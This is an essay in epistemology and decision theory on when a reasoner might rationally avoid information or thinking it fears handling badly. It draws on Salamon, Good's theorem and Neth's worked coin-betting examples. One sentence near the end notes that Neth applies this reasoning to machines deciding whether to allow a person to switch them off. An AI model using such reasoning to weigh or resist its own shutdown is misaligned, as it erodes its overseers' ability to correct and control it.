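# Whether to avoid hypotheses you might reason about badly, and how to earn trust in your own reasoning

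## The fear of thinking badly about a question

Avoidance means choosing not to examine a hypothesis, or learn what bears on it, before acting. It can come from laziness, dread of the answer, or a reasoner's distrust of its own thinking. A reasoner with this distrust expects to handle the hypothesis badly and end up with false beliefs or harmful actions that it would have avoided by leaving the question alone. Philosophers study parts of this problem under several other headings, but the plainest statement of it is Anna Salamon's *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010), a post on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and its faults.

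Salamon begins with four subjects that make her hesitate. One is Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth living as a believer. Another is infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes if the universe contains infinitely many people, so that helping any finite number of them seems to leave the total unchanged. The other two are the simulation argument, which holds that people may well be living inside a computer simulation, and the possibility that she is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that formed by chance, with false memories. She writes that she is afraid of losing her bearings and "believing mistaken things".

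Salamon also gives more everyday examples. A religious person won't question his faith for fear of talking himself out of a truth and being damned for it. Someone who never walks alone at night won't re-examine the rule for fear of reasoning her way into danger. Salamon calls the view behind such behaviour "Ostrich Theory", the view that people act more sensibly if they don't think further. Some people hold it without putting it into words. Others argue for it, and she counts among them people who recommend "outside views", judgments based on how similar cases turned out rather than on the details of the case at hand. A commenter thought this unfair, because advice to defer to outside views or experts is about how much weight to give one's own thoughts relative to other sources, and a person can follow it while thinking hard. That seems right, so distrusting one's own reasoning doesn't necessarily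 lead to avoiding a question.

### Fear of error and its neighbours

Salamon separates the fear of error from three other fears. People fear unpleasant conclusions ("What if it's my fault?"). They fear social censure for changing their politics, or for no longer believing that a friend's divorce was justified. And they fear that some part of them will misuse what they learn. A former smoker may refuse to read about the benefits of nicotine because he would use them as an excuse to start again. Someone else may not want to know how easily she could save lives in Africa, in case she ends up giving her money away.

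In each of these three cases, the avoider can accept that the belief is true and still worry about how it will feel, how others will react, or what she will do with it. Whether a true belief is worth having despite these effects is a serious question, and one commenter complained that Salamon had skipped it. A man with an idealised picture of his wife may be better off not investigating her past. A member of a religious community who decides that its observances rest on superstition must either pretend otherwise or face the social consequences. People can have these worries without doubting their own reasoning. Only the fear of error depends on that doubt. It is also odder, because the avoider wants true beliefs but suspects that inquiry, the usual way of getting them, will leave her with fewer.

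In practice, it can be hard to separate avoiding bad news from avoiding bad reasoning. LessWrong's *Bucket Errors*, a reference page on a term that Salamon introduced in 2016, describes a child who refuses to believe that she made a spelling mistake because she thinks such mistakes are incompatible with becoming a writer. She has tied the two questions together, so if she admitted the mistake, she would also wrongly conclude that she cannot be a writer. She is therefore partly guarding against an error, even though her refusal looks like an ordinary flinch from bad news.

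Another commenter doubted that Salamon's own hesitation was a fear of inaccurate conclusions, and suggested that she feared disorientation. On this reading, she worries that she might lose her ability to reason through a problem and come out safely, which she relies on for everything else. Losing that ability may be harder to recover from than holding one false belief, because people need sound judgment to find their mistakes.

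### Does explicit reasoning make people act worse?

Salamon argues that thinking something through can make people act worse, implausible as that sounds. She lists people whose theories, in her view, had this effect, and who would have done better to rely on habit or wordless intuition. The list includes most early Communists and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who wrote a treatise on the human effects of technology and murdered innocent people. It also includes people who go to great lengths to keep kosher, many who have gone to war for religion or nation, and friends of hers so scrupulous about literal honesty that they refused jobs requiring a loyalty oath and would not click on the user agreements of video games.

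She thinks Kaczynski's beliefs were about as crazy as most people's, and that he was unusual in acting on them. Most people act from habit, emotion and imitation, and make up their reasons afterwards, so their abstract beliefs do little damage. A Christian who acted on his stated beliefs might give away all his possessions and rejoice at the death of a child who seemed sure of heaven. Somebody "99% confident" about an election might bet her life savings on it.

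Phil Goetz's *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009), which Salamon cites as an explicit Ostrich Theory, argues that a culture that has lived with a dangerous idea for a long time develops blind spots that keep people from acting on it. People who grow up in a religion learn which commandments they can ignore. Adult converts have not learned this and sometimes try to obey those commandments too. Reason can have the same effect by removing a blind spot while leaving the dangerous idea in place. Tyrrell McAllister's *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017) puts the point in logical form. Suppose a person holds a false belief P that affects nothing else she believes or does. Reasoning then convinces her that P implies Q. If she keeps P, she has to accept Q as well, so a valid inference has spread the error.

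This mechanism is believable, but the evidence for it is thin. Goetz cites a study of 75 Muslim terrorists, of whom over half had gone to a Western college and only 9 percent had attended a madrassa. He suggests that Western habits of seeking consistency had removed their immunity. But people who go abroad to study differ in many ways from people who stay at home. A commenter similarly argued that changing religion as an adult takes zeal, so many converts will have been zealous to begin with. Salamon's list has a related weakness, since she chose cases that ended badly and didn't count the people whom explicit reasoning had rescued from a bad habit or a bad war. Her examples establish that reasoning can make conduct worse, but not how often it does.

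A commenter called cousin_it raised a more basic objection, that the examples don't concern reasoning at all. The kosher household and the religious soldier both put ideals above personal gain. They act too much on their stated values rather than on their stated beliefs. According to cousin_it, someone who used reasoning for personal gain would need few of Salamon's precautions, because he could drop any crazy practice that didn't help him.

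Michael Vassar, whom Salamon credits with many of the essay's points, answered that people do die in religious wars because of abnormally explicit reasoning. Another commenter suggested that a group might find a principle that works in one setting, extend it by deduction to a setting where it does harm, and override a twinge of conscience because the deduction looks valid. The commenter's example was the Catholic Church, which values human life and openness to procreation, and kept opposing condoms during the AIDS epidemic. Others in the thread thought argument had little to do with such things and attributed them to the pleasure of feeling superior, fear of rejection by peers, and territorial or ethnic interest.

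Nobody in that exchange had evidence that could decide between these explanations of war. On some of Salamon's examples, cousin_it is probably right. People who keep kosher strictly or refuse a loyalty oath may simply value doing so, in which case it is hard to say what they got wrong. The claim that self-interested reasoning is safe is weaker. A different commenter joined a multi-level marketing company, a scheme in which sellers profit by recruiting other sellers, and lost a year and most of their friends as a result. The reasoning that led there was "all very logical", while the warnings from friends and family were all rules of thumb. This is one person's recollection, but it is the clearest case in the discussion of explicit argument being wrong when it conflicted with custom and instinct.

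It also shows that cousin_it's safeguard of dropping whatever fails to help works well only if failure shows quickly. The marketing recruit had months of doubts before leaving. Any reward from Pascal's wager would come after death, and it is hard to say what disappointing result would show someone that she had reasoned badly about living in a simulation. A reasoner cannot wait for bad results and then stop on subjects like these, so the objection does little to resolve Salamon's own four hesitations.

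### Credence, conditionalization and expected utility

Three ideas from epistemology and decision theory make it possible to say more exactly what might go wrong.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80 percent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain and, if her credences fit together properly, 0.2 in no rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credences to action through betting. In a simple version, a person with a credence of 0.8 in rain can pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

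Conditionalization is the rule that, on learning E, a reasoner's new credence in anything should equal her old credence in it given E. To apply it, she sets every possibility that E rules out to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Suppose that the woman who never walks alone at night starts with these credences about a route home:

| | Few crimes on record | Many crimes on record |
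|---|---|---|
| Route is dangerous | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Route is safe | 0.5 | 0.1 |

She looks up the record and finds few crimes, so she sets the right-hand column to zero and divides each entry in the left-hand column by that column's sum, 0.6. Her credence that the route is dangerous falls from 0.4 to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act. Expected utility theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it is a mild nuisance, worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Since this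 is less than 5, she should take the umbrella.

In a choice like the walker's, bad thinking does practical harm only when it moves a credence past the point at which the decision changes. With the same numbers, her two acts are equally good when her credence in rain is 0.5. Suppose that her evidence supports 0.6, but she thinks further about the clouds, makes a mistake, and arrives at 0.4. Leaving the umbrella now looks to her to be worth 6, so she leaves it. By the credence her evidence supports, leaving it is worth only 4, while taking it is worth 5. If the mistake had moved her credence to 0.55 or 0.9 instead, she would still have taken the umbrella and lost nothing.

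Conditionalization doesn't account for a slip of this kind. It covers how to respond to evidence, and on the usual reading a reasoner who has learned nothing new should change nothing. Standard theory also gives the reasoner a credence of 1 in every logical truth from the start. Such a reasoner would have no reason to fear thinking, because thinking would never change its credences. Real people's credences do change when they think. In 1915, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein worked out that general relativity implied a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and he became more confident in the theory although astronomers had had the data for at least fifty years. Philosophers generally regard his change of mind as reasonable, but they have trouble reconciling it with conditionalization. If calculating can improve a person's credences in this way, a mistake in the calculation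 can also make them worse.

### Not thinking, doubting, and declining to act

A person who says she doesn't take the simulation argument seriously may never have considered it. Or she may have considered it and found it improbable, or even found it fairly probable and decided to live as before. These attitudes differ in ways that matter for avoidance.

Someone who has never considered a hypothesis may have no credence in it, which differs from having a credence of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to model this. Suppose a student knows of two theories and finds the second twice as credible as the first, a ratio of 1:2. Her credence in the first, given that one of the two is true, is 1/3. Then she hears of a third theory and finds it as credible as the first. The ratio becomes 1:2:1, and her credence in the first, given that one of the three is true, drops to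 1/4. She doesn't have to take back any earlier judgment about the third theory, because she had made none. If she had instead started with a credence of 0 in it, conditionalization could never have raised it, because rescaling zero gives zero.

A low credence, by contrast, is an opinion, and it can determine how a person acts when enough is at stake. If Pascal's heaven has a credence of one in a thousand and a utility of a million, it adds 1,000 to the expected utility of a devout life. If the reward is infinite, any credence above zero makes that expected utility infinite. So finding heaven improbable is not enough to protect a person from the wager.

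A high credence doesn't guarantee action either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who is very confident of something but reasonably refuses a cheap bet on it because she loathes the anxiety of betting. Salamon thinks most people's abstract beliefs are about this detached from their actions. According to one of her commenters, the economist Steven Landsburg concluded that Christians who don't act on their stated beliefs don't hold them. If Salamon is right, someone can become convinced of a strange hypothesis and carry on much as before. But if Landsburg is right, real conviction will affect what she does, so she has more reason to be careful about what she lets convince her.

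Someone who avoids a question can still have a credence about it, high or low. The night walker already has an opinion about the streets but declines to examine it. Meanwhile, she keeps acting on the habit that the examination would have tested. One commenter on Salamon's essay recommended this as a general policy: find some people whose lives seem tolerable, do what they do, and believe what they believe. Another replied that the policy works only while enough other people are trying to get the right answer, and that it will never do better than the average. Someone who avoids a question therefore still depends on somebody's judgment, even if it is not her own.

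Salamon thinks that people mostly don't need to avoid hypotheses they might reason about badly. She argues that a friend who is often wrong does little harm to people who know his limitations, and she sets out five skills for learning the limitations of one's own reasoning. She promises that with these skills "we can walk into rationality without fear", but a commenter who loved the essay found that too strong. Neither settles when a reasoner is better off avoiding a hypothesis, given how badly it might think about it, or what would entitle the reasoner to trust its conclusion if it goes ahead.

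## Working out when it pays not to think about something

Under standard decision theory, a person should never avoid free information, meaning information that changes only her credences and not her options or what she values. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by taking free information before she chooses, and expects to gain whenever it might change her choice. But the proof relies on an assumption that someone who distrusts her own reasoning does not meet, so the people in Salamon's essay who refuse to examine a belief aren't necessarily making a mistake.

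Others found the result before Good. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) traces it to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in notes he never published.

### Good's theorem

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information* (2023), illustrates the theorem with a horse race. Horses A and B will race tomorrow, and a bettor thinks each equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 if that horse comes first and loses $2 otherwise. At a credence of 1/2, each bet is worth 1/2 × $1 − 1/2 × $2 = −$0.50, so she would rather not bet. But she can first read an accurate weather forecast. She thinks rain and sunshine equally likely, and she gives A a 3/4 chance of winning in rain and B a 3/4 chance in sunshine. Her options then have these expected values in dollars:

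| | Rain | Sunshine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 0.25 | −1.25 | −0.50 |
| Bet on B | −1.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the forecast, she has to pick a row and accept its average, and the best average is 0. With the forecast, she can pick the best entry in whichever column is true. That entry is 0.25 in both columns, so the forecast is worth $0.25 to her.

The same reasoning works for any table of this kind. Write p(E) for her credence that she will learn E, and EU(f | E) for the expected utility of act f given E. Then:

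Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max Σ p(E) × EU(f | E)

The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Bradley and Steele (2016) say in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that the average of the maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average. After learning, she can still choose the row that looks best now, whatever the column, and get the same average. She does better if another row beats it in at least one column.

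The theorem is about expected value, so she may still be unlucky. In an example from Bradley and Steele, one urn holds ten black marbles and another holds ten white ones. A coin toss decides which urn a marble will come from, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. If she bets without knowing the urn, her expected gain is 1. Finding out first raises it to 1.5, because she will bet only if the marble will come from the black urn. If she learns that it will come from the white urn, her expectation falls from 1 to 0, but she was still right to find out.

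The theorem doesn't apply to a good deal of ordinary avoidance, because getting the information has drawbacks. Reading every review of a vacuum cleaner takes time, and hearing the end of a novel spoils it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. The theorem also doesn't cover Salamon's fears of unpleasant conclusions and of social censure, since they are about the harm that comes from holding a belief.

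Free information can also be unwelcome to people who choose or learn in ways that Good did not consider. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* that a person who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may reject free information because it could mislead her into a worse choice. Bradley and Steele describe how a person with a range of credences instead of a single one may pay to avoid evidence that would widen the range.

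Another exception arises when a person's choices are evidence about her situation. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the predictor expected the chooser to take it alone. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds a free look inside the opaque box before the choice, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. Some decision theorists judge an act by how good the news of performing it would be. On their view, the chooser should refuse to look, because she would then take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

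Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* discusses a stranger failure. A viewer glances from a distance at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4. Her glance rules out only the position opposite the true one. If the hand points to 1, she can't exclude 4, 1 or 2. Two of these are even, so she becomes 2/3 confident that the position is even and accepts a bet that wins $0.40 if it is and loses $0.60 if it isn't. The position is odd, so she loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, with odd and even reversed for 2 and 4. She conditionalizes on what she sees but still loses every time, because she can't tell exactly what her glance has ruled out.

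None of these people needs to doubt her own reasoning, but the exception that matters most for the fear of thinking badly arises when someone doubts hers.

### Certainty about one's own future reasoning

Skyrms pointed out that the proof covers only a decision maker who believes with probability 1 that she will update by conditionalization and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. He gives an example of each belief failing. A prisoner expects a villain to implant a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. A compulsive loser updates correctly and then picks the worst act available. Salamon's former smoker, who avoids reading about nicotine, is like the loser because he worries about his choices, while someone who fears reasoning badly is closer to the prisoner.

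Graves (1989) had noticed a related gap in Good's argument. Good treats information a person could acquire later as though she already had it. In practice, time passes between deciding to learn and acting on what she has learned, and her reasoning can go wrong during that time.

Skyrms made the assumption explicit without objecting to it. Neth argues that it is false of most people, and that it should be. He distinguishes updating by conditionalization from being certain that one will. A person might always conditionalize without ever being certain that she will, or might be certain and then fail to do it. The theorem depends on the certainty, because a person deciding whether to look can go only by what she expects to do afterwards. Someone who lacks this certainty is a modest reasoner.

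Neth gives several arguments for modesty. Whether someone will conditionalize is an empirical matter, and a person who might have a stroke tomorrow can't be sure that she will reason well afterwards. Psychologists have found that people regularly fail to conditionalize. They neglect base rates and so overestimate the probability of rare events, and they commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting tails because a fair coin has just landed heads. Anyone who knows of these findings, or remembers making such a mistake, has evidence that she may make one in the future.

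She could also never give up her certainty. Suppose she learns she has taken a drug that makes people prone to the gambler's fallacy. She ought to become less confident in her next few inferences. But if her credence that she reasons badly were 0, it would stay at 0 whatever she learned about the drug.

A defender of the theorem could reply that rational people ought to conditionalize. Neth can accept that, because people may not do what they ought to do. A runner can sensibly plan to finish a 10K race while thinking she might drop out. People may also be unsure which rule to follow when updating their beliefs. Igor Douven has argued that a rule based on inference to the best explanation sometimes reaches the truth faster than conditionalization does.

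These arguments show that the chance of bad reasoning is above zero, but not that it is large. The possibility of a stroke is too remote to affect most decisions. The psychological findings matter more in practice because the errors they describe are common. Whether a small chance of error matters depends on what the reasoner is choosing between, as Neth's two examples show.

### Ann's two coin problems

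In the first example, someone will flip a fair coin twice, and Ann can bet on heads or tails for the second flip or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2. At even odds, either bet loses $0.50 on average, so if she chooses now, she declines and gets $0. She can instead watch the first flip before choosing.

If she reasons properly, the first flip changes nothing and she still declines. But Ann thinks there is some chance, ε, that she will commit the gambler's fallacy. On seeing heads, she would become 90 percent confident that the second flip will land tails, and the reverse if she saw tails. A bet on tails would then seem to be worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, so she would take it. By her present credences, that bet is worth −$0.50. The value of watching the first flip is therefore

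(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × (−1/2) = −ε/2.

This is negative for any positive ε. If ε is 0.1, she should be willing to pay up to five cents to avoid seeing the coin land. She avoids the information because, on her evidence, she might commit the fallacy, even if she never does.

Neth concedes that this example is a bit odd, because the first flip could never have helped Ann. In his second example, it can. The coin now has a bias unknown to Ann. Her credence that the second flip will land heads is 1/2, and it should rise to 2/3 if she sees the first land heads. She can decline to bet, or she can bet on either heads or tails. A moderate bet wins or loses $1, and a very risky bet wins $2 or loses $10.

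This time Ann's worry is that she will overreact. Suppose that, on seeing heads, she might jump to a credence of 0.95 that the next flip will be heads too. (Neth uses 0.9, at which the moderate and very risky bets are exactly tied. Moving it to 0.95 breaks the tie and changes no other number.) The table gives the expected value of each option, in dollars, at the three credences that matter:

| | 1/2 (before looking) | 2/3 (proper response to heads) | 0.95 (overreaction to heads) |
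|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate bet on heads | 0 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Very risky bet on heads | −4.00 | −2.00 | 1.40 |

If she responds properly, she makes the moderate bet and gains 1/3 on average. If she overreacts, she makes the very risky bet, because it now looks like the best one. To find out what that mistake would cost her, Ann has to use the credence that she now thinks the evidence would support, which is 2/3. At 2/3 the very risky bet is worth −2. The case of tails is the mirror image. So the value of looking is

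(1/3)(1 − ε) − 2ε.

If Ann has a 5 percent chance of overreacting, looking is worth about 22 cents. At 10 percent it is worth 10 cents, and at 20 percent it costs her about 13 cents. The value reaches zero when ε is 1/7, or about 14 percent. Above that, she does better to bet or decline without looking, even though the first flip is relevant and free to watch.

Neth also proves that every modest reasoner faces some possible decision in which she should refuse free information. He constructs a bet whose break-even point falls between the credence she should reach and the one she might reach. Suppose that some piece of evidence supports a credence of 0.6, but she might respond with 0.7. A bet that wins $35 or loses $65 breaks even at 0.65. At 0.6 it is worth −$5, so she should decline. At 0.7 it looks worth +$5, so she would accept. However small the possible error, some bet will turn it into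 a loss. She may never meet that bet, so the proof doesn't give her a reason to avoid information in general.

The proof assumes that her departures from conditionalization have nothing to do with which act is best. Under this assumption, Neth shows that doubt about how she will update can lower the value of information below what Good's formula gives, but can never raise it above that. The assumption is needed because a clairvoyant who saw a fair coin land heads and correctly foresaw tails on the next toss would also depart from conditionalization, and would benefit from it.

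### How large a risk of error is too large

Ann's second problem has a simple general form. Let G be the amount by which a reasoner expects to improve on choosing now if she looks and reasons well. Let L be the amount by which she expects to do worse than choosing now if she looks and reasons badly. Looking is then worth

(1 − ε)G − εL,

which is negative when

ε > G/(G + L).

For Ann, G is 1/3 and L is 2, which gives the threshold of 1/7. In her first problem G is 0, so the threshold is 0 and any chance of error justifies avoidance.

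| Loss from reasoning badly | Avoid if the chance of it exceeds |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the gain | 80% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| 6 times the gain | about 14% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% |

Only the ratio of L to G affects the threshold. If every payoff in Ann's second problem were a thousand times larger, she should still look whenever her chance of overreacting was below 1/7. So a question's importance is not by itself a reason to avoid it. Avoiding a question makes sense when you could lose much more by reasoning badly than you could gain by reasoning well. Anything that limits the possible loss in advance, such as a cap on Ann's bets, raises the threshold.

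As with the walker's umbrella, only an error that changes the choice counts towards ε. The very risky bet is better than the moderate one only at credences above 0.9, so if Ann overreacted and ended up at 0.85, she would still make the moderate bet and be no worse off. Someone who often makes small mistakes may therefore have less reason to avoid a question than someone who is usually right but occasionally makes a large one.

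Ann might also fail by giving the evidence no weight, in which case she does no better than if she hadn't looked. If she has a 50 percent chance of being this stubborn, her threshold for overreaction drops from 1/7 to 1/14. Stubbornness does no harm itself here, but it means looking helps her less often, which leaves fewer gains to offset the occasional disaster.

A habit of avoidance can lose money overall even when each refusal seems prudent. Suppose that Ann faces her second problem 100 times, with a different coin each time and a 5 percent chance of overreacting. If she always looks, she can expect to overreact five times, losing about $10 in total, and to gain about $31.67 in total from the other 95. A policy of never looking therefore forfeits about $21.67. Yet the chance that she overreacts at least once is over 99 percent, so she will almost certainly remember a time when looking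 went badly, and that memory will be a poor guide to whether she should look.

The blanket policy does even worse if her reliability varies by subject. Suppose her chance of overreacting is 2 percent in half of the 100 problems and 30 percent in the other half. Looking every time would lose her about $4, because the average chance, 16 percent, is above the threshold. Looking only where she is reliable would gain her about $14. Never looking is therefore better than always looking, but both are mistakes if she can tell the two kinds of problem apart. A person who knows that she reasons badly about religion, for example, has learned little about whether to avoid a question about mortgages.

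Neth thinks modesty explains why people sensibly turn down information in ordinary life. A teacher who grades papers without knowing the students' names can't give too much weight to the A George got last time. An investor who doesn't check her portfolio every day is less likely to trade on meaningless fluctuations. A patient might decline a blood test because a small rise within the normal range could lead to needless tests. And it can be wise not to listen to a manipulative person even if everything he says is true, because he has chosen what to say for its effect.

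In these cases the information is usually of little value, so even a modest risk of overreaction can exceed the threshold. But the examples have other explanations, and Neth admits that he has no conclusive argument for his own. A patient may dread bad news. Institutions often impose blind grading on their teachers, and Good noted in 1974 that his argument doesn't work when one person decides whether another should learn something.

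The threshold is harder to apply to a serious question than to a coin, because the reasoner has to supply G, L and ε herself. She has to estimate ε, the chance that she will reason badly, using the same mind whose reliability is in doubt. She bases G and L on her present view of what each possible discovery should make her think. Ann's present view is sound, since the 2/3 follows from a standard rule for coins of unknown bias. Salamon's believer, who won't question his faith for fear of damnation, would set L very high. By his own figures he is right not to look, but those figures come from the beliefs he refuses to examine. The calculation can therefore show that avoidance makes sense given a person's present beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are sound.

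### Objections to Ann's avoidance

An obvious objection is that the gambler's fallacy is irrational, so Ann's problems show only how to deal with an irrational future self, not whether a rational person should avoid information. Neth replies that Ann can be rational now and still think her future self might be irrational. If all her friends have committed the fallacy and she is much like them, it would be unreasonable for her to be certain that she is the exception. Even if she plans to conditionalize and always succeeds, she may not be entitled to take success for granted.

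Neth's general result also covers someone who is sure that she will respond rationally but unsure whether the rational response is to conditionalize. She too departs from Good's assumption, so in some possible decision it will be worth her while to avoid free information.

The reply succeeds, though the objector is right that Good's theorem still holds for someone who is certain that she will reason as she should. Recent defenders of the value of evidence tend to state the theorem with that restriction. Campbell-Moore and Salow, for example, list the worry that one will misjudge the evidence among the ordinary reasons for not gathering it. Neth disputes the unrestricted claim that rational people should always accept free and relevant information. So the restricted theorem doesn't apply to someone who avoids a hypothesis because she fears reasoning badly about it.

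Another objection is that Ann could look and then ignore what she saw. Bradley and Steele, writing about people with imprecise credences, remark that any sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence instead of paying to remain ignorant of it. But if Ann overreacts, the evidence won't seem unhelpful to her. She will think she has found an excellent bet. Neth assumes that she foresees this and treats her later choice as a fact to plan around, which makes her what decision theorists call a sophisticated chooser.

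Ye instead considers a resolute chooser, who works out beforehand which plan is best and then follows it, whatever she has come to think in the meantime. Ye argues that if she is certain she will do this, more free evidence is always at least as good for her as less, even if she doubts that she will update her beliefs rationally. This is because evidence adds to the plans she can follow. Without a forecast, she can plan to take an umbrella or to leave it. A forecast lets her keep either plan or make a new one, which is to take the umbrella only if the forecast is for rain.

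Ye sets Neth's modest reasoners aside in a footnote, but the argument is directly relevant to Ann. Before the first flip, her best plan is to make the moderate bet on whichever side comes up. If she is certain to stick to it, looking is worth 1/3 whatever the value of ε, because an overreaction would change her opinion but not her bet. Ye suggests that she could make sure she sticks to the plan by using a device that carries it out automatically or stops her from reconsidering.

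This is a real alternative to avoidance, but a person who doubts that she will update properly may also doubt that she will keep to a plan that has come to look second-best. Even partial resolve is useful, though. Suppose Ann has a 50 percent chance of reconsidering, and would overreact 20 percent of the time if she did. Her chance of making the very risky bet is then 10 percent, which is below 1/7, so she should look.

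Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should be resolute in this way. Critics object that it can require her to act against her preferences at the time of acting, while defenders find it inconsistent to judge a plan best and then abandon it when it is time to act. Ye takes no side. Such planning is also not always possible. Ann can plan for heads and for tails because she knows that these are the only two results, but someone about to think hard about infinite ethics or the simulation argument can't list in advance the conclusions she might reach, so she can't decide beforehand what to do about each.

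In his dissertation, *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (2023), Neth also considers the worry that modesty can lead a person to make a series of choices that together guarantee a loss. Many decision theorists treat such choices as proof of irrationality, but Neth compares them to buying insurance, which is reasonable even when the house doesn't burn down. He also applies his argument about information to machines that must decide whether to let a person switch them off.

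### Thinking as well as observing

Good's theorem, as stated so far, is about observation, where the reasoner reads a forecast or watches a coin toss and conditionalizes on what she learns. But most of Salamon's hesitations are about thinking, which may give a person nothing new to conditionalize on.

Skyrms shows that the theorem can cover thinking too. He drops every assumption about what causes the change in credence, so that it could be an experiment, a vague impression or a sudden insight. In place of conditionalization he requires what he calls condition M. In its simplest form, the reasoner's present credence in any claim, given that she will end up with a certain set of credences, must equal the credence that this set assigns to the claim:

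Pr(q | final credences are pr\*) = pr\*(q)

If she supposes that an hour's thought will leave her 80 percent confident of something, then on that supposition she must be 80 percent confident of it now. This is a version of the principle philosophers call Reflection. When it holds, she can treat "I ended up with these credences" as an experimental result, and Good's proof still applies.

Condition M amounts to regarding the coming change of mind as a way of learning something. Ulysses doesn't regard the sirens' song this way. He expects it to make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. Even supposing that his credence in the danger will soon be below 0.1, his present credence in it stays above 0.1, so he makes sure he can't act on what he hears. Ann violates the condition too, since her present credence in heads, given that she will end up 95 percent confident of heads, is only 2/3.

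So Good's theorem covers thinking only for someone who already trusts the thinking she is about to do, and a person who fears reasoning badly about a hypothesis lacks that trust. She may still do better to think about it, depending on the stakes. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in a mathematical conjecture and expects an hour's thought to take her to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. She also expects to be overconfident: given that she ends at 0.8, she now thinks the conjecture only 60 percent likely, and given that she ends at 0.2, she thinks it 40 percent likely. Condition M therefore fails. But if she can bet on either side at even stakes of $1, she expects to be right 60 percent of the time, so the hour of thought is worth 20 cents to her. If she instead stands to win $1 or lose $2, she will still bet after thinking, because her new credence will make the bet look worth 40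 cents. By her present credences that bet is worth −20 cents, so she would do better not to think about the conjecture.

Unlike watching a coin, thinking also carries the risk of never ending. Skyrms describes a demon that is good at predicting people's choices and puts money under whichever of two boxes it expects a person not to choose. As the person leans towards one box, she takes this as evidence that the money is under the other, so she leans back. If she goes on like this and never chooses, her deliberation wasn't free, even if each step was. Anyone who always waits for one more piece of free information has a similar problem, since she will never act.

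For this reason, Skyrms argues, a reasoner should judge a way of deliberating as a whole and count the chance of reaching no decision among its drawbacks. One remedy he mentions is a time limit, with a default choice that takes effect if she hasn't decided by then.

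## Choosing between ignoring, postponing and considering a hypothesis

A person who doubts her reasoning about a hypothesis can ignore it, postpone it, hand it to someone else, think about it after ruling out certain actions, or think about it and then do whatever seems best. Ulysses rules out actions by having his sailors tie him to the mast, while the sailors ignore the sirens with wax in their ears.

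### Ignoring it

A person who ignores a hypothesis still has to act, and what she does will make sense at some credences in it and not at others, even though ignoring it can feel like taking no position.

Suppose a hiker can cross a snow slope or take a longer path around it. If the slope is stable, crossing saves her an hour, which she values at 1. If it is unstable, crossing is worth −99. Going around is worth 0 either way. If p is her credence that the slope is unstable, crossing is worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 99, or 1 − 100p, so she should cross only if p is below 1 percent. If she refuses to think about avalanches and crosses as usual, she does what someone with a credence below 1 percent would do. If a careful look at the slope would have brought her credence to 5 percent, then by that credence crossing is worth −4, and her refusal to think leaves her 4 worse off than going around.

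Her habit also takes no account of the stakes. If she would still cross when an avalanche was ten times as bad, her behaviour makes sense only if her credence in an avalanche is below about 0.1 percent. If she would cross however bad it was, she is acting as if her credence were zero. Salamon's night walker may do the opposite. If no gain would persuade her to walk home alone, she is acting as if the danger were certain.

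Ignoring a hypothesis is quick, and it protects a person from her own mistakes and from clever people who want to mislead her. It works well when her usual behaviour is sensible, but if that behaviour is wrong, she may not find out until it has done harm.

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a more confident kind of ignoring. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that people shouldn't be open-minded towards an argument when they know that its conclusion is false. By open-mindedness he means being willing to lose some confidence if, after time spent on the argument, every step seems compelling and you can't find a flaw. His case has three steps:

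1. People can sometimes know something controversial even though they can't answer an argument against it. Zeno's arguments that nothing moves can seem compelling at every step, but people still know that things move.
2. If you know something, you should do whatever it gives you a decisive reason to do. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

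If you know that a conclusion is false, you know that the argument for it is misleading, so you should disregard the argument. Philosophers call similar reasoning the dogmatism paradox, because each step looks right but the result, which Fantl accepts, seems to justify stubbornness.

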